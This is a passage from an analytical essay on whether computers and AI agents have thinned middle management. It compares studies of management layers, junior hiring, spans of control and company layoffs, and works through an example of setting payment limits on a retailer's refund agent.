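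The researchers treated a company as an adopter once its job advertisements asked for experience with the tools. They counted managers from online career profiles and compared 622 adopters with 941 similar non-adopters. Managers made up about 25% of staff on average. After adoption, that share fell by 0.8 percentage points, or about 3%, relative to the non-adopters. In a company of 1,000 people, that is roughly 244 managers instead of 252. Advertisements for other jobs also used 5% to 7% more terms associated with working independently and cooperating with colleagues, which the researchers expected to see if staff needed less supervision.

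The adopters added managers more slowly than other staff, and more managers left, but management did not shrink overall. At Energy Inc. and in the two cities, by contrast, large cuts came only after a financial shock. A growing company can reduce its share of managers without dismissing any, so nobody has to make an unpopular decision and the change can follow the technology more closely.

The size of the fall is uncertain. When the researchers took both the number of managers and total staff from online profiles, the fall shrank to 0.2 percentage points and was only marginally significant. When they used adoption by a company's peers to predict its own, to better isolate cause and effect, the fall grew to 6.2 points. They found no such change after companies adopted Tableau, a charting program with no direct use for collaboration, which makes it less likely that any modern software would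 have given the same result. But companies chose when to adopt the tools, and the researchers say they can't be confident that the tools caused the change.

### How the three views score

"Manager" means a division or section head in the city studies, the head of a plant in the work by Bloom and colleagues, and anyone in the top two of four seniority levels in the study of collaborative tools. Those two levels include executives and probably some senior specialists who manage nobody. We therefore can't combine the figures into one estimate of what computers did to middle management, but we can compare the patterns with what each view predicted.

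| Test | Determinist view | Choice view | Interaction view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Partly right | Mostly right | Right that work and control both matter |
| Variation | Weak | Strong | Partly supported |
| Timing | Right about gradual change, weak on layoffs | Right about layoffs | Largely untested |
| Mechanism | Right in some departments | Right in others | Some support |

The 155-city survey makes the choice view the best explanation of the direction of change, but the survey also found that the content of managers' work mattered, as the interaction view predicts. The interaction view also predicts reversals. New City's middle management did grow and then shrink, but the reversal followed the city's revenue, and nothing in the study suggests that users had remade the systems.

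The two cities ended up with almost the same number of middle managers despite having such different systems, which is a problem for determinism. The result fits the choice view better, since top managers controlled computing in both cities and faced the same kind of pressure. The effects that Bloom and colleagues found are consistent across companies, but too small to explain most of the differences between plants. None of these studies followed organisations that began alike to see whether they drifted apart, as the interaction view predicts.

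The timing of the cuts is harder to count for or against determinism. Energy Inc. and New City had much of the necessary software years before they made large cuts, and they made the cuts when executives needed to save money. A determinist can explain the cuts at Energy Inc. by competition, which is part of the theory. The slack argument could also explain New City's cuts, if its systems had already made some managers unnecessary and the recession merely exposed this. But Old City made substantial cuts at the same time without systems that had made managers unnecessary.

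Old City also provides the clearest evidence of what caused the loss of middle management jobs. Its public works department went from 13 middle managers to 3 after 1990, although it used only 26 of the 59 computer applications available to it and its operations staff grew from 126 to 153. The police and other public safety services used a larger share of the applications available to them and lost only 3 of their 45 middle managers, so computers can't have determined which jobs went. Contracting out some services, such as vehicle maintenance, may explain part of the difference, but that was also a decision by managers.

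In New City the systems did take over some managers' tasks. The city manager also learned from the budgeting system that some departments counted six or seven hours as a full day's work when they calculated their staffing, and so imposed a single method. The system also helped the city manager see how other departments worked and which of their tasks a computer could do. A system that top managers bought to control spending thus gave them ideas for further changes, much as the interaction view predicts. We know little about how middle managers responded, because the study mostly followed staffing and the decisions of top managers.

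### The verdict on the 1958 forecast

Leavitt and Whisler's forecast of a sharp fall in middle management looked most accurate around 1990. Pinsonneault and Kraemer cite figures from Cascio showing that middle managers were 5% to 8% of the American workforce but 17% of those dismissed between 1989 and 1991. Computers made it easier to do without middle managers, but economic pressure played a large part in when they were dismissed, and the earlier studies had found increases in their numbers as often as decreases.

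Sixty years after the forecast, managers were becoming a smaller share of staff in the companies covered by the study of collaborative tools, but their number was still growing. Between 2010 and 2019, the number of managers grew by about 2.8% a year, while the number of other employees grew by 4.6% a year.

Leavitt returned to the subject in *Why hierarchies thrive* (Leavitt, 2003), which describes hierarchy as still the basic structure of most, if not all, large organisations. This is compatible with the forecast of a thinner middle, but it suggests he had come to think that the persistence of hierarchies needed explaining.

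The forecast that most remaining middle managers would become routine technicians was less accurate. Whisler reported that computers had made middle managers' work more routine in the insurance companies he studied, but in a 1987 survey by Millman and Hartwick, 75 middle managers from 14 organisations said office automation had made their work more demanding, interesting and important. People may be reluctant to describe their own jobs as dull, so the survey probably overstates the improvement. However, Shaul's interviews in eight companies in different industries also pointed to broader and more complex jobs, with less time spent on control and more on planning and directing.

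Leavitt and Whisler's prediction that decisions would move to the top was about half right. In the plants that Bloom and colleagues studied, intranets moved decisions up and ERP moved them down. Many companies bought both, and at the average plant the two effects would have roughly cancelled out.

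## What AI adoption has done to management layers so far

Most claims that AI is shrinking middle management rest on company announcements or on surveys of what people have noticed or expect. Researchers have measured much less, and their best data on hierarchies ends in 2023, before most of today's AI agents existed.

The Korn Ferry figure of 41% is weak evidence that AI has removed management layers. According to Goldman, it comes from 15,000 professionals worldwide who reported on their own employers. It therefore counts employees rather than companies, so one big employer that removed a layer could account for many of the answers. It also covers layers removed for any reason, not only because of AI. Expectations are even weaker evidence. *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) describes a Conference Board survey of 775 leaders in which 38% expected AI to mean fewer middle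 managers and 4% expected cuts among top executives, though leaders have an obvious interest in the second answer.

Banerjee and colleagues warn against treating such reports as evidence that AI itself eliminated the jobs. Management layers also change when a company grows, restructures, or buys other technology, and when economic conditions change.

### Counting layers from résumés

Companies rarely publish full organisation charts, so in *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) used the online résumés of 7 million employees to infer the charts of 3,128 American public companies from 2016 to 2023.

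The method ranks a company's jobs by how people move between them. If 50 analysts have become senior analysts and only two people have moved the other way, senior analyst is probably the higher job. If 20 senior analysts have become project leads and 18 project leads have become senior analysts, the two jobs are probably on the same level. An algorithm looks for the ranking that counts as many moves as possible as promotions. Many rankings do equally well, so it averages them, and it groups jobs into one layer when their order is too uncertain. The result describes only the largest set of jobs connected by these moves in each company, which covers over 70% of the staff records at the typical company.

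By this count, the average company has ten layers, with a median of eight and a maximum of 45, which is more levels than any chain of command has. A layer here is closer to a step on a promotion ladder than to a level of authority, and many of the lower steps include no managers. A company that merged its "analyst" and "senior analyst" grades could have one fewer layer and the same number of managers.

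The average also depends heavily on the details of the method. In a revised version covering 3,454 companies and 18.1 million employees, Ewens and Giroud put the average at six layers instead of ten.

Ewens and Giroud measured AI adoption by the share of a company's job advertisements that asked for AI skills, and compared each company with itself over time. Companies had fewer layers after they adopted AI. The result held for four versions of the adoption measure, but only at the 10% significance level, meaning chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten if AI and layers were unrelated. Researchers usually want one in twenty. The four versions overlap a great deal, so they aren't four separate confirmations. However, Ewens and Giroud point out that a company's number of layers changes little from year to year, which makes any effect hard to detect. The finding also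 held after the revision that changed the average so much.

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result using a different method in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*. They measured AI investment from résumés and job advertisements and compared it with the seniority of each company's staff. As companies invested in AI, the share of junior staff rose, while the shares of middle managers and senior staff fell. The workforce also became more educated and more technical. As with the companies that adopted collaborative tools, a falling share of managers doesn't necessarily mean fewer managers, because hiring extra junior staff for AI projects would also lower it.

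Both studies mostly describe AI before agents, and largely before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Companies that advertised for AI skills in those years wanted people who could build systems to predict or classify things, such as which customers would leave. Those systems could not request figures from colleagues, follow up with them and write up the answers. The studies are therefore evidence about how companies reorganise around AI expertise, and only indirect evidence about what happens when software takes over a manager's coordination work.

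### Three studies of the years after ChatGPT

Research on generative AI has mostly found changes lower in the hierarchy. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, revised May 2026) followed more than 280,000 American companies from 2015 to 2025. It counted a company as an adopter once the company had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, and found 10,433 adopters. Junior employment at adopters began to fall relative to other companies in early 2023 and was about 9% lower six quarters later. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so.

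Adopters hired fewer juniors than other companies did, but they didn't fire more, and fewer of their juniors left. The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, sooner than companies can usually automate work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that executives stopped filling posts they expected AI to take over, though they can't test this directly. They add that the decline may prove temporary if executives expected too much of AI.

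*AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025) compares American companies more exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, measuring exposure by how much of a company's work in October 2022 a language model could do or greatly speed up. By 2024, the junior share of new positions at the more exposed companies had fallen by about 4%, and the mid-level share had risen by about as much. But starting pay for those mid-level positions fell by 5.9%, nearly as much as for junior ones, and the people who took them had less education than before.

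Mid-level pay is falling even as the number of mid-level jobs grows. Azar and colleagues think this is because displaced juniors and people promoted early are competing for those jobs. They also think companies are redefining what a mid-level title means. If so, some of the growth consists of junior jobs with mid-level titles.

In the third study, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) used data on 21,559 American companies from their own employers, the business-payments company Ramp and the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. The data included what each company paid AI suppliers. Over the two years after adoption, the top third by AI spending per employee had about 10% more staff, and 12% more entry-level staff, than similar companies that had not yet adopted AI. Lighter spenders showed no significant change. The gains were concentrated in the information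 sector, and adopters had been growing faster than other companies before they bought any AI.

| Study | What counts as AI use | Change at companies that use it more |
|---|---|---|
| Ewens and Giroud | Advertising for AI skills | Fewer layers |
| Babina and colleagues | AI skills in résumés and advertisements | Larger junior share, smaller middle and senior shares |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertising for someone to install generative AI | Fewer juniors, no break in senior growth |
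| Azar and colleagues | Doing work that AI could do in 2022 | More of the new jobs at mid-level, fewer at junior level |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Paying AI suppliers | More staff at heavy spenders, including juniors |

### How all of these can be true

The last three studies disagree even though all of them took their employment histories from Revelio. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from which companies they compared and how they grouped employees.

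Revelio rates the seniority of every job on a seven-point scale. Azar and colleagues call levels three and four mid-level, while Kharazian and colleagues count everyone from level four up as a manager. By that second definition, Azar and colleagues' mid-level group includes both managers and experienced staff who manage nobody. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare only juniors and seniors, so they don't report results for middle managers separately.

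Most of these findings could occur together in one company. A hypothetical company has 40 team leaders, who report to 8 section heads, who report to 2 division heads. It removes the section heads, leaves 15 junior vacancies unfilled and hires 20 experienced specialists. It now has one fewer layer, as Ewens and Giroud would expect, and 15 fewer juniors, as Hosseini and Lichtinger would expect. The specialists count as mid-level employees, so mid-level employment has grown by 12, consistent with the growth found by Azar and colleagues. But the company has a sixth fewer section heads and team leaders, so reading "mid-level" as "middle manager" would mistake a decline for growth.

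The findings on junior staff are harder to reconcile. Babina and colleagues found a growing junior share, while the two academic studies of generative AI found the opposite. The simplest explanation is that the technology changed. Companies needed recruits with technical training to build the earlier systems, whereas generative AI can do much of the work companies used to give recruits. If so, the reversal resembles the opposite effects of ERP and intranets on plant managers, and supports the determinist view that a technology's particular capabilities matter. But the studies also measured AI differently, which may explain part of the reversal.

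Hosseini and Lichtinger's 9% fall and Kharazian and colleagues' 12% rise can both be accurate for the companies studied, but they can't both be the general effect of AI on junior jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters were mostly large, making up under 4% of companies but about 16% of employment. Kharazian and colleagues studied Ramp's customers, which lean towards technology and office work. A young software company that has just raised money can buy AI and hire people in the same year, with the funding explaining both. Kharazian and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing adopters with companies that adopted later, but companies may well adopt AI when they expect to grow.

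### Managers and spans in 2026

Official US figures show no collapse in management employment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 19.5% of employed Americans worked in management, business or financial occupations in October 2026, compared with a yearly average of 19.0% in both 2023 and 2024. One month isn't strictly comparable with a yearly average, and the category includes accountants and other specialists. But the bureau's count of people in management occupations alone didn't fall either. It was 20.7 million in January 2025 and 20.9 million a year later. None of these figures separates middle managers from the rest.

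Spans of control have widened, but less broadly than headlines suggest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The megamanager era*, wrote that the average American manager now oversees 12 people, nearly double the figure when the polling company Gallup began tracking it in 2013. Gallup's own report, Harter's *Span of Control*, puts the increase at nearly 50%. The average rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, largely because the share of teams with 25 or more people grew by two percentage points, while the median stayed at five or six.

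A few very large teams can raise the average team size without changing the median. If 100 managers each have a team of six and two of them move to teams of 60, the average rises to about 7.1 while the median stays at six. So in 2025 the typical manager's team had not grown, but a small minority of managers had much larger teams and therefore a different kind of job.

The *State of Talent Report* (2026) from the investment firm SignalFire puts the number of engineers per engineering manager at about 12 in the biggest technology companies, up from 10, and at about 15 in start-ups. Lichtenberg reports that Meta set up its new applied AI engineering division with 50 employees per manager. Because that division had no existing management layers to cut, the ratio shows what Meta's executives now think is workable rather than how many managers AI has replaced.

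The number of employees per manager has also risen at small businesses. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) cites figures from the payroll company Gusto for 8,500 of them, where the number rose from a little over three in 2019 to nearly six in 2025. Many of these businesses didn't replace managers who left. Two dates are too few to tell how much of the change came before ChatGPT.

### Gartner's forecast

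The research company Gartner made the most quoted prediction about AI's effect on management layers. According to *Middle Management is Being Rewritten, Not Removed* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025), Gartner predicted that by 2026 one in five companies would use AI to eliminate more than half of their middle-management roles. Lichtenberg gives a much milder version, in which one in five businesses plan to use AI to streamline their management layers. The milder version could easily be true, since a company can plan to streamline without committing to any specific change.

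Nobody seems to have counted the companies that met the stronger forecast, but we can roughly check it against employment figures. If a fifth of companies removed half of their middle managers, and those companies were typical in size, about a tenth of all middle managers would have lost their posts. If only a third of the 20.7 million Americans in management occupations were middle managers, that would be about 690,000 people. The total in management occupations instead rose by 186,000 over the following year, and the wider category's share of employment was higher still in October 2026.

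Quartz reported that American advertisements for middle-management jobs in late 2025 were about 42% below their peak, so other companies are unlikely to have hired as many middle managers as the first group dismissed. The forecast covered more than the United States, but it has almost certainly failed as a description of the economy, even if a few companies fit it. In June 2026 Andy Williamson, chief executive of the training company ONLC Training, told Goldman that the largest reorganisations were still concentrated in companies with advanced digital systems.

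### Amazon and Cloudflare

Amazon is a standard example of AI-driven flattening, but the reasons it has discussed in public for removing management layers, as Harter summarises them, were to lower costs and streamline oversight. Neither aim depends on AI. Fortune (2025) described the removal as part of a push towards a "leaner, AI-ready structure", but a company can prepare its structure for AI years before it has AI that does the work.

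Cloudflare, which runs and protects internet traffic for other companies, gave a fuller explanation after dismissing about a fifth of its workforce in 2026 while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that "the vast majority of those we laid off last week were measurers", a group in which he included middle managers and people in finance, legal work, internal auditing and revenue recognition. He said the company was keeping its "builders", such as engineers, and that its "sellers" were fairly safe. He also said that it had a record number of vacancies and that the layoffs were meant to change the kind of work people did, not to reduce the number of employees.

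New City and Old City lost managers because the money ran out. Record revenue rules out that explanation in Prince's case, and the vacancies also make a general cash shortage unlikely. Prince's account therefore looks more like substitution by AI than Amazon's does.

Yet if the company had cut wherever AI could do most of the work, engineers should have been near the top of the list. Goldman notes that many people consider them among the most exposed because AI codes so well. A determinist can answer that cheaper code makes each engineer more valuable, so a growing company wants more engineers but gains nothing from more internal reports than it needs. This is reasonable, but it depends on what executives think the company needs more of, and calling some employees "measurers" is a judgment about whose work counts. In the remarks Goldman quotes, Prince lists types of job, not tasks that agents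 had already taken over, so the remarks don't establish that agents were doing the work before the company cut the jobs. Executives also have reasons to present such decisions as inevitable.

### Other causes

Companies may have hired too many managers and then corrected the mistake. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a table of federal employment data, shows that the number of full-time employees in management occupations rose 13%, from 13.9 million in 2019 to 15.8 million in 2023, then fell to 15.6 million in 2025. After such a rise, cuts at some companies would be unsurprising even without AI. Sharma repeats a claim by the consulting firm McKinsey that the average company added at least one layer over the past decade, which would strengthen the case. But McKinsey sells advice on removing layers, and Ewens and Giroud found that hierarchies became flatter between 2016 and 2023. There is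 therefore better evidence that companies had too many managers than that they had too many layers.

The decline in vacancies for middle managers fits the timing of rising interest rates. Advertisements peaked in April 2022, as American rates began to rise and seven months before ChatGPT came out. AI can't have started that decline, though it may have prolonged it. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested whether interest rates explain the fall in junior jobs they found. They saw no sign that junior employment reacts more at companies that adopted AI than elsewhere when the central bank surprises the markets. They also compared companies within the same industry, so that the technology sector's boom and slump after the pandemic wouldn't distort the result. Those checks make AI a more credible cause of the fall in junior jobs, but they don't apply to middle managers.

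The evidence is strongest for competition as a cause of flatter hierarchies. In the revised version of their paper, Ewens and Giroud report that companies facing greater threats in their product markets adopt flatter hierarchies. A determinist can claim this as support, since competition forces firms to use cheaper technology. But the finding would support the argument about AI only if AI adoption reduced layers more at threatened companies than at less threatened ones. If threatened companies flatten by the same amount with or without AI, competition is a rival explanation.

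In the same data, companies with more management layers had higher operating profits than others of similar size in the same industry and year, although they had higher overheads and less revenue per employee. Profitable companies may be able to afford more managers, as the arithmetic about thin margins suggests. But the result gives no sign that companies with many layers were at a disadvantage to flatter ones before 2023.

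Investor pressure is hard to separate from all of these. Between 2016 and 2023, buying shares in the 25% of companies with the most management layers and shorting the 25% with the fewest would have earned no significant extra return, so shareholders had no obvious reason to demand flatter structures for their own sake. They may still demand lower costs, particularly from companies that are spending heavily on AI. According to Axios, it was unclear whether AI was replacing managers' work, and the cuts were a way to save money as AI spending grew.

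This would make AI a cause of the cuts even if it did none of the managers' work. Suppose a company has to find $50 million a year for computing and dismisses 250 managers who cost $200,000 each. The chief executive could truthfully say that the managers lost their jobs because of AI. But the company could have cut marketing or dividends or delayed a building project instead, so the technology explains why it needed savings but not why it chose to dismiss those managers. Someone who looked only at the dates would see that the number of managers fell after the company adopted AI and conclude that agents had replaced them.

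### Which findings separate the three views

Ewens and Giroud's main finding, that companies have fewer management layers after adopting AI, fits all three views. Determinists would say that AI did some of the managers' work. Supporters of the choice view would say that executives who buy AI also tend to want fewer managers beneath them. Under the interaction view, companies might have reorganised after seeing what their new systems could do. The smaller share of middle managers in Babina and colleagues' study can be explained in the same three ways. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know who inside each company controls the AI, which mattered so much in the survey of 155 cities. Job advertisements and payments to suppliers show that a company has adopted AI, but not whether its top or middle managers decide how to use it.

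The early fall in junior hiring is more useful evidence. If executives stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, AI's capabilities can't have been the immediate cause, since most of them didn't exist yet. This favours the view that managerial choice decided the timing. A technological determinist can fairly reply that the executives were acting on a forecast of the technology, and that the forecast may have been good. If so, junior employment at these companies would stay low as AI takes over the work, whereas it should recover if the executives were only following a fashion.

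Gallup's figures on team size bear on variation, the best of the four tests. Companies everywhere can buy much the same models, yet most managers still have about six people while a small group has 25 or more. The choice view predicts this wide spread, but the first years of any successful technology look similar, so only later figures can distinguish the two views. If the median starts to climb towards the average, determinists will have been right about the direction of change but will have expected it too soon. If the median is still six in 2030 while some companies run teams of 50, determinists will need another explanation.

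Support for the interaction view depends on finding organisations that have reversed their management cuts, and there are hints of where to look. Lichtenberg reports that one in three human-resources leaders said their organisations had lost critical knowledge through restructuring around AI, and that the remaining staff couldn't replace it. Some of those organisations may hire managers again, perhaps under another title and to supervise agents as well as people. Studies that count only layers or job titles could miss this, because the new managers might sit at a different level from the old ones and do a different job.

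## Who decides what AI agents may do, and whether managers are adapting as before

A company that buys an AI agent still has to decide which tasks the agent will do, what permissions it will have, how many steps it may take unsupervised, and who may change these limits later. These decisions can affect managers' jobs as much as the purchase does, because they determine how much work is left for people.

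### A refund agent

Suppose an online retailer receives 1,000 refund requests a day. Its agent reads the customer's message, finds the order, checks the delivery record and the refund policy, decides whether to give a refund, pays the customer and writes back. If the agent had read-only access, it could only recommend a decision, and staff would make every payment. If it also had access to the payment system, it could pay small refunds itself and send larger ones to staff.

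To choose the limit, the retailer can compare the cost of checking requests with the money it would lose by not checking them. Assume that a check takes two minutes, costs 60p and catches every mistake. The figures for one day might then look like this:

| Size of refund | Requests | Average refund | Cost of checking them all | Loss without checks if 2% are wrong | Loss without checks if 0.2% are wrong |
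|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £50 | 800 | £25 | £480 | £400 | £40 |
| £50 to £200 | 150 | £120 | £90 | £360 | £36 |
| Over £200 | 50 | £500 | £30 | £500 | £50 |

The agent should pay refunds without a check whenever its error rate multiplied by the average refund is less than the cost of a check. If it wrongly pays 2% of requests, the retailer should limit unchecked refunds to £50. If it wrongly pays 0.2%, the retailer should raise the limit to £200 but keep checking the largest refunds. Staff would spend about 33 hours a day on checks if the agent couldn't pay any refunds alone, under seven hours with a £50 limit, and under two hours with a £200 limit.

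Calculating the limit from the agent's error rate, as a determinist might, leaves out refunds that the agent wrongly refuses. Those refusals cost the retailer nothing that day, but some of the customers will never come back. A customer service manager who worries about those customers might let the agent pay generously and have staff review its refusals. With the same agent and the same data, a finance director who looks only at payments might do the reverse.

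The retailer also has to enforce the limit. A written instruction not to pay more than £50 works only if the agent follows it, whereas a limit in the payment system blocks any larger payment. The two methods can put different people in control. The service manager could probably rewrite the instructions in an afternoon, for example to give customers of five years or more the benefit of the doubt, but changing the payment limit might need the finance director's consent.

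### How much companies allow

In 2025 most companies tightly limited what their agents could do on their own. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents, analysed 86 systems in use or on trial, and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems. Of the surveyed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, people had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helped clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks.

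The teams also restricted what their agents could access or change. One agent could write bug reports for engineers but couldn't change the running system. Another had the same access rights as whoever was using it. Agents that dealt with customers often needed a person's approval at critical steps. About half of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, and the teams interviewed said they started with internal users because mistakes did less damage and experts were available to catch them.

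*Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) found similar caution at 12 companies that used agents to develop software. On a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, seven companies had reached level 1 in their production work, four level 2 and one level 3. At level 2, agents did jobs such as writing documentation or reviewing code, and people or automated tests checked the output before anyone relied on it.

The products allow much more than this. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents in their index could start work when an e-mail arrived or a database changed, and finish it without human involvement. Suppliers also decide part of an agent's scope before a customer chooses anything. Three agents for programmers asked for confirmation before editing files or running commands, while four agents that operate a web browser asked only before riskier steps such as logging in or paying. Only 20 of the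 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them.

Companies have probably loosened some of these limits since, because the models have improved a lot. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed, and they recruited many of their respondents through their own professional networks. But the gap between what the products allowed and what companies permitted was wide enough to need explaining.

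### Whether reliability explains the limits

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) offers the determinist explanation that companies restrict agents because current models aren't yet reliable enough to work alone for long. Even rare errors add up over a long task, which supports this explanation. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step spoils the result, it will complete ten steps correctly about 90% of the time, but fifty steps only about 60% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will complete fifty steps correctly about 95% of the time. A tenfold fall in errors would therefore justify much longer runs, even if no one's interests had changed.

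In Pan and colleagues' survey of people building agents, 38% named technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. But most of them were engineers describing the problems they work on, and a company's lawyers might have ranked those problems differently.

Reliability doesn't fully explain how much people let agents do, though. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, the longest sessions in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The length rose smoothly across model releases, whereas it should have jumped with each new model if capability had been the only constraint. Anthropic concluded that existing models could work more independently than their users let them. Experienced users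 also approved actions automatically more often. This fits the interaction view, since people gave the agent more scope as they got used to it. But users may also have started giving it longer tasks, so we can't attribute the whole increase to trust.

All 12 software companies could get capable agents. How much autonomy the agents had depended on whether a company could limit their access to information and check their output well enough. This finding is consistent with both views. Old software that gives every user access to everything is a technical obstacle, because a company using it can't safely give an agent a narrow permission. But someone decides whether to spend money on replacing that software or on something else.

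The limits on an agent affect what goes wrong, whatever explains them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 documented incidents involving agents and separates an agent's capability from how much people allowed it to do alone. An agent that misreads the refund policy produces a bad recommendation if it has read-only access, and a bad payment if it can issue refunds itself. The paper also notes that companies often have to choose between letting an agent run to the end of a long task and approving every step. The refund limit avoids that choice because every refund has an amount. Many management tasks, such as reorganising a rota or replying to a complaint, have no comparable number on which to set a limit.

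### Founders who agree about AI and still delegate differently

To separate capability from choice, researchers need to know both what decision-makers believe an agent can do and what they let it do. Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning asked about both in *Delegating to AI* (2026), a survey of 199 founders of North American technology start-ups. Their companies had 16 employees on average, and two-thirds sold something that included generative AI. According to Antoine Buteau's summary of the paper, founders first estimated how often AI could handle a customer-service inquiry as well as a skilled person, then said how likely they would be to give the work to a person, to a person working with AI, or to AI alone.

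The founders put the chance of using a person with AI at 74%, a person alone at 42% and AI alone at 39%. They rated each option separately, so the figures don't add up to 100%. Founders who thought more highly of AI were more willing to delegate to it, but even those who agreed that it could match a person on about half of inquiries differed sharply on whether they would let it work alone.

Colaiacovo and Koning then randomly assigned founders to see either optimistic or pessimistic evidence about AI's performance in customer service. Those who saw the optimistic evidence rated AI's performance about 5 percentage points higher and were about 4 points more willing to delegate to AI alone. Beliefs about performance still explained only a minority of the differences in willingness to delegate.

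The experiment fits the determinist view fairly well, because delegation rose almost as much as the belief did. If that ratio held over a wider range, founders who came to believe that AI could match a person on every inquiry, instead of half, would be about 40 points more willing to let it work alone. The ratio may not hold, because the remaining inquiries could be the ones founders least want to hand over. But the result suggests that better agents will be allowed to do more on average, while individual companies still differ a lot.

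The same founders also differed in how much they thought AI had helped them. They estimated that without generative AI they would need 55% more employees on average, but the median was 17% and the most common answer was zero. Founders who had deliberately built AI into their companies' procedures gave an average of 91%, compared with 24% for those whose employees used it informally. These are guesses about a hypothetical situation, and founders who have reorganised their companies around AI have a motive to believe it was worthwhile. The survey also covers only founders of very small companies, which have no middle managers to carry out the founder's decisions.

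### Middle managers as gatekeepers

In larger companies, managers below the top usually have to carry out the decision. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, tested whether information could change these managers' plans. In November 2025 they recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain through an online panel and randomly assigned each to watch one of three two-minute videos. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies for comparison. The managers then said whether they intended to expand or reduce AI use in their teams, whether they would argue for AI use in the company, and what they planned for staffing.

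The video about displacement lowered managers' intentions to adopt AI and argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the managers who saw it scored below the comparison group's average, compared with the half expected if the video had no effect. It also lowered their staffing plans by 0.2 standard deviations. The video about productivity had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already thought well of AI, but it made managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to argue for it.

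This fits poorly with the simplest version of the determinist view. The displacement video described AI as able to do a good deal of employees' work. If managers mainly wanted to cut costs, the video should have made AI more attractive to them, but it made AI less attractive. Merritt and colleagues found that managers saw fewer benefits and more risks in AI after watching it, and that these two changes explained the drop about equally.

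The experiment gives less support to the idea that managers were protecting the size of their departments. Managers with that motive would have resisted AI and kept their hiring plans, but these managers scaled back their plans for both AI and hiring. They also became no more willing to argue for hiring people or against layoffs. Plans to adopt AI fell more among managers who had expected to hire, which suggests that many became cautious about changing anything.

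An intention stated a few minutes after a video is also weak evidence of what a manager will decide at work. Before the videos, about 70% of the managers expected their teams to use more AI over the next year, and about 75% reported at least moderate support for AI from executives. A manager who hesitates at first may give in later if the chief executive insists. The sample also ranged from first-line supervisors to senior leaders, so the results aren't specific to middle managers. They do show that people with authority over a team can become less willing to use AI when they learn more about what it can replace.

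### Rank and the use of AI

If seniority gives people more control over AI, senior employees should be keener on it. *Positional Technology* (Keum and Wang, 2026) tested this with anonymous employee reviews on Glassdoor, which list an employer's pros and cons separately. It compared people in the same occupation, company and year. Senior employees mentioned AI more often among the pros and wrote about it more positively, in connection with strategy and productivity. Junior employees wrote about it more negatively, in connection with skills, careers and relations at work.

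Differences in how often people mentioned AI were explained at least as well by their rank as by how much of their occupation's work AI could do. This supports the choice view, because if only the technology's capabilities mattered, people with the same kind of job and employer should react alike. But mentioning AI in a review doesn't mean using it. Keum and Wang also assume that senior managers decide whether to adopt AI and how to configure it, so their results are consistent with that premise but don't test it. Senior people could like AI better simply because it is more useful for their work.

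Managers use AI more than other employees do. Keum and Wang cite a 2026 Census Bureau survey in which 20.8% of executives and 9.9% of administrative workers used it. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 American employees. By early 2026, just over 40% of senior leaders used AI several times a week, as did slightly smaller shares of supervisors and project managers, compared with just over 20% of employees who managed nobody.

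Makridis, who works at Gallup, also found that employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently, after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics. Employees who got useful feedback at work were more likely to see a clear strategy, so he suspects that people infer the strategy more from their managers' daily behaviour than from official announcements.

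His model explains why this might matter. An employee increases the share of work done with AI until the extra benefit no longer exceeds the extra effort and risk. The company can raise the benefit by training people and connecting AI to its systems, and the manager can raise it further by explaining what AI is for. The manager can also lower the risk by making it safe to get things wrong. In a simple version:

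share of work done with AI = benefit × safety

Suppose the benefit is 0.3 and safety is 1, so employees do 30% of their work with AI. Raising either by half brings the share to 45%, but raising both by half brings it to about 68%. An executive who pays for better tools may therefore be disappointed if middle managers punish mistakes, and a tolerant manager can't do much with bad tools. In this model, no single level of the hierarchy decides how much AI a company uses.

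The 27-point difference is a correlation, and causation may partly run in the other direction. People who use AI every day are more likely to have read their company's guidance on it, and companies where AI is useful have more reason to write guidance. Makridis also followed people who changed employers, which partly accounts for some people liking new technology more than others. In that group, frequent use without a clear strategy went with more burnout, and a clear strategy offset most of the difference. But employees' use of AI is different from what a company allows its agents to do, since an employee can use a chatbot all day in a company that doesn't let any agent send an e-mail.

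Middle managers have some influence over AI, as their predecessors had over earlier computer systems. Those predecessors fared better than Leavitt and Whisler expected, helped by five conditions. They often controlled the systems, executives relied on them to collate information, and much of their work was unstructured. The systems also took years to settle, and the new information the systems produced created new work. Managers who expect to adapt to agents as their predecessors did to computers are assuming that enough of these conditions still hold.

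### Control of the systems

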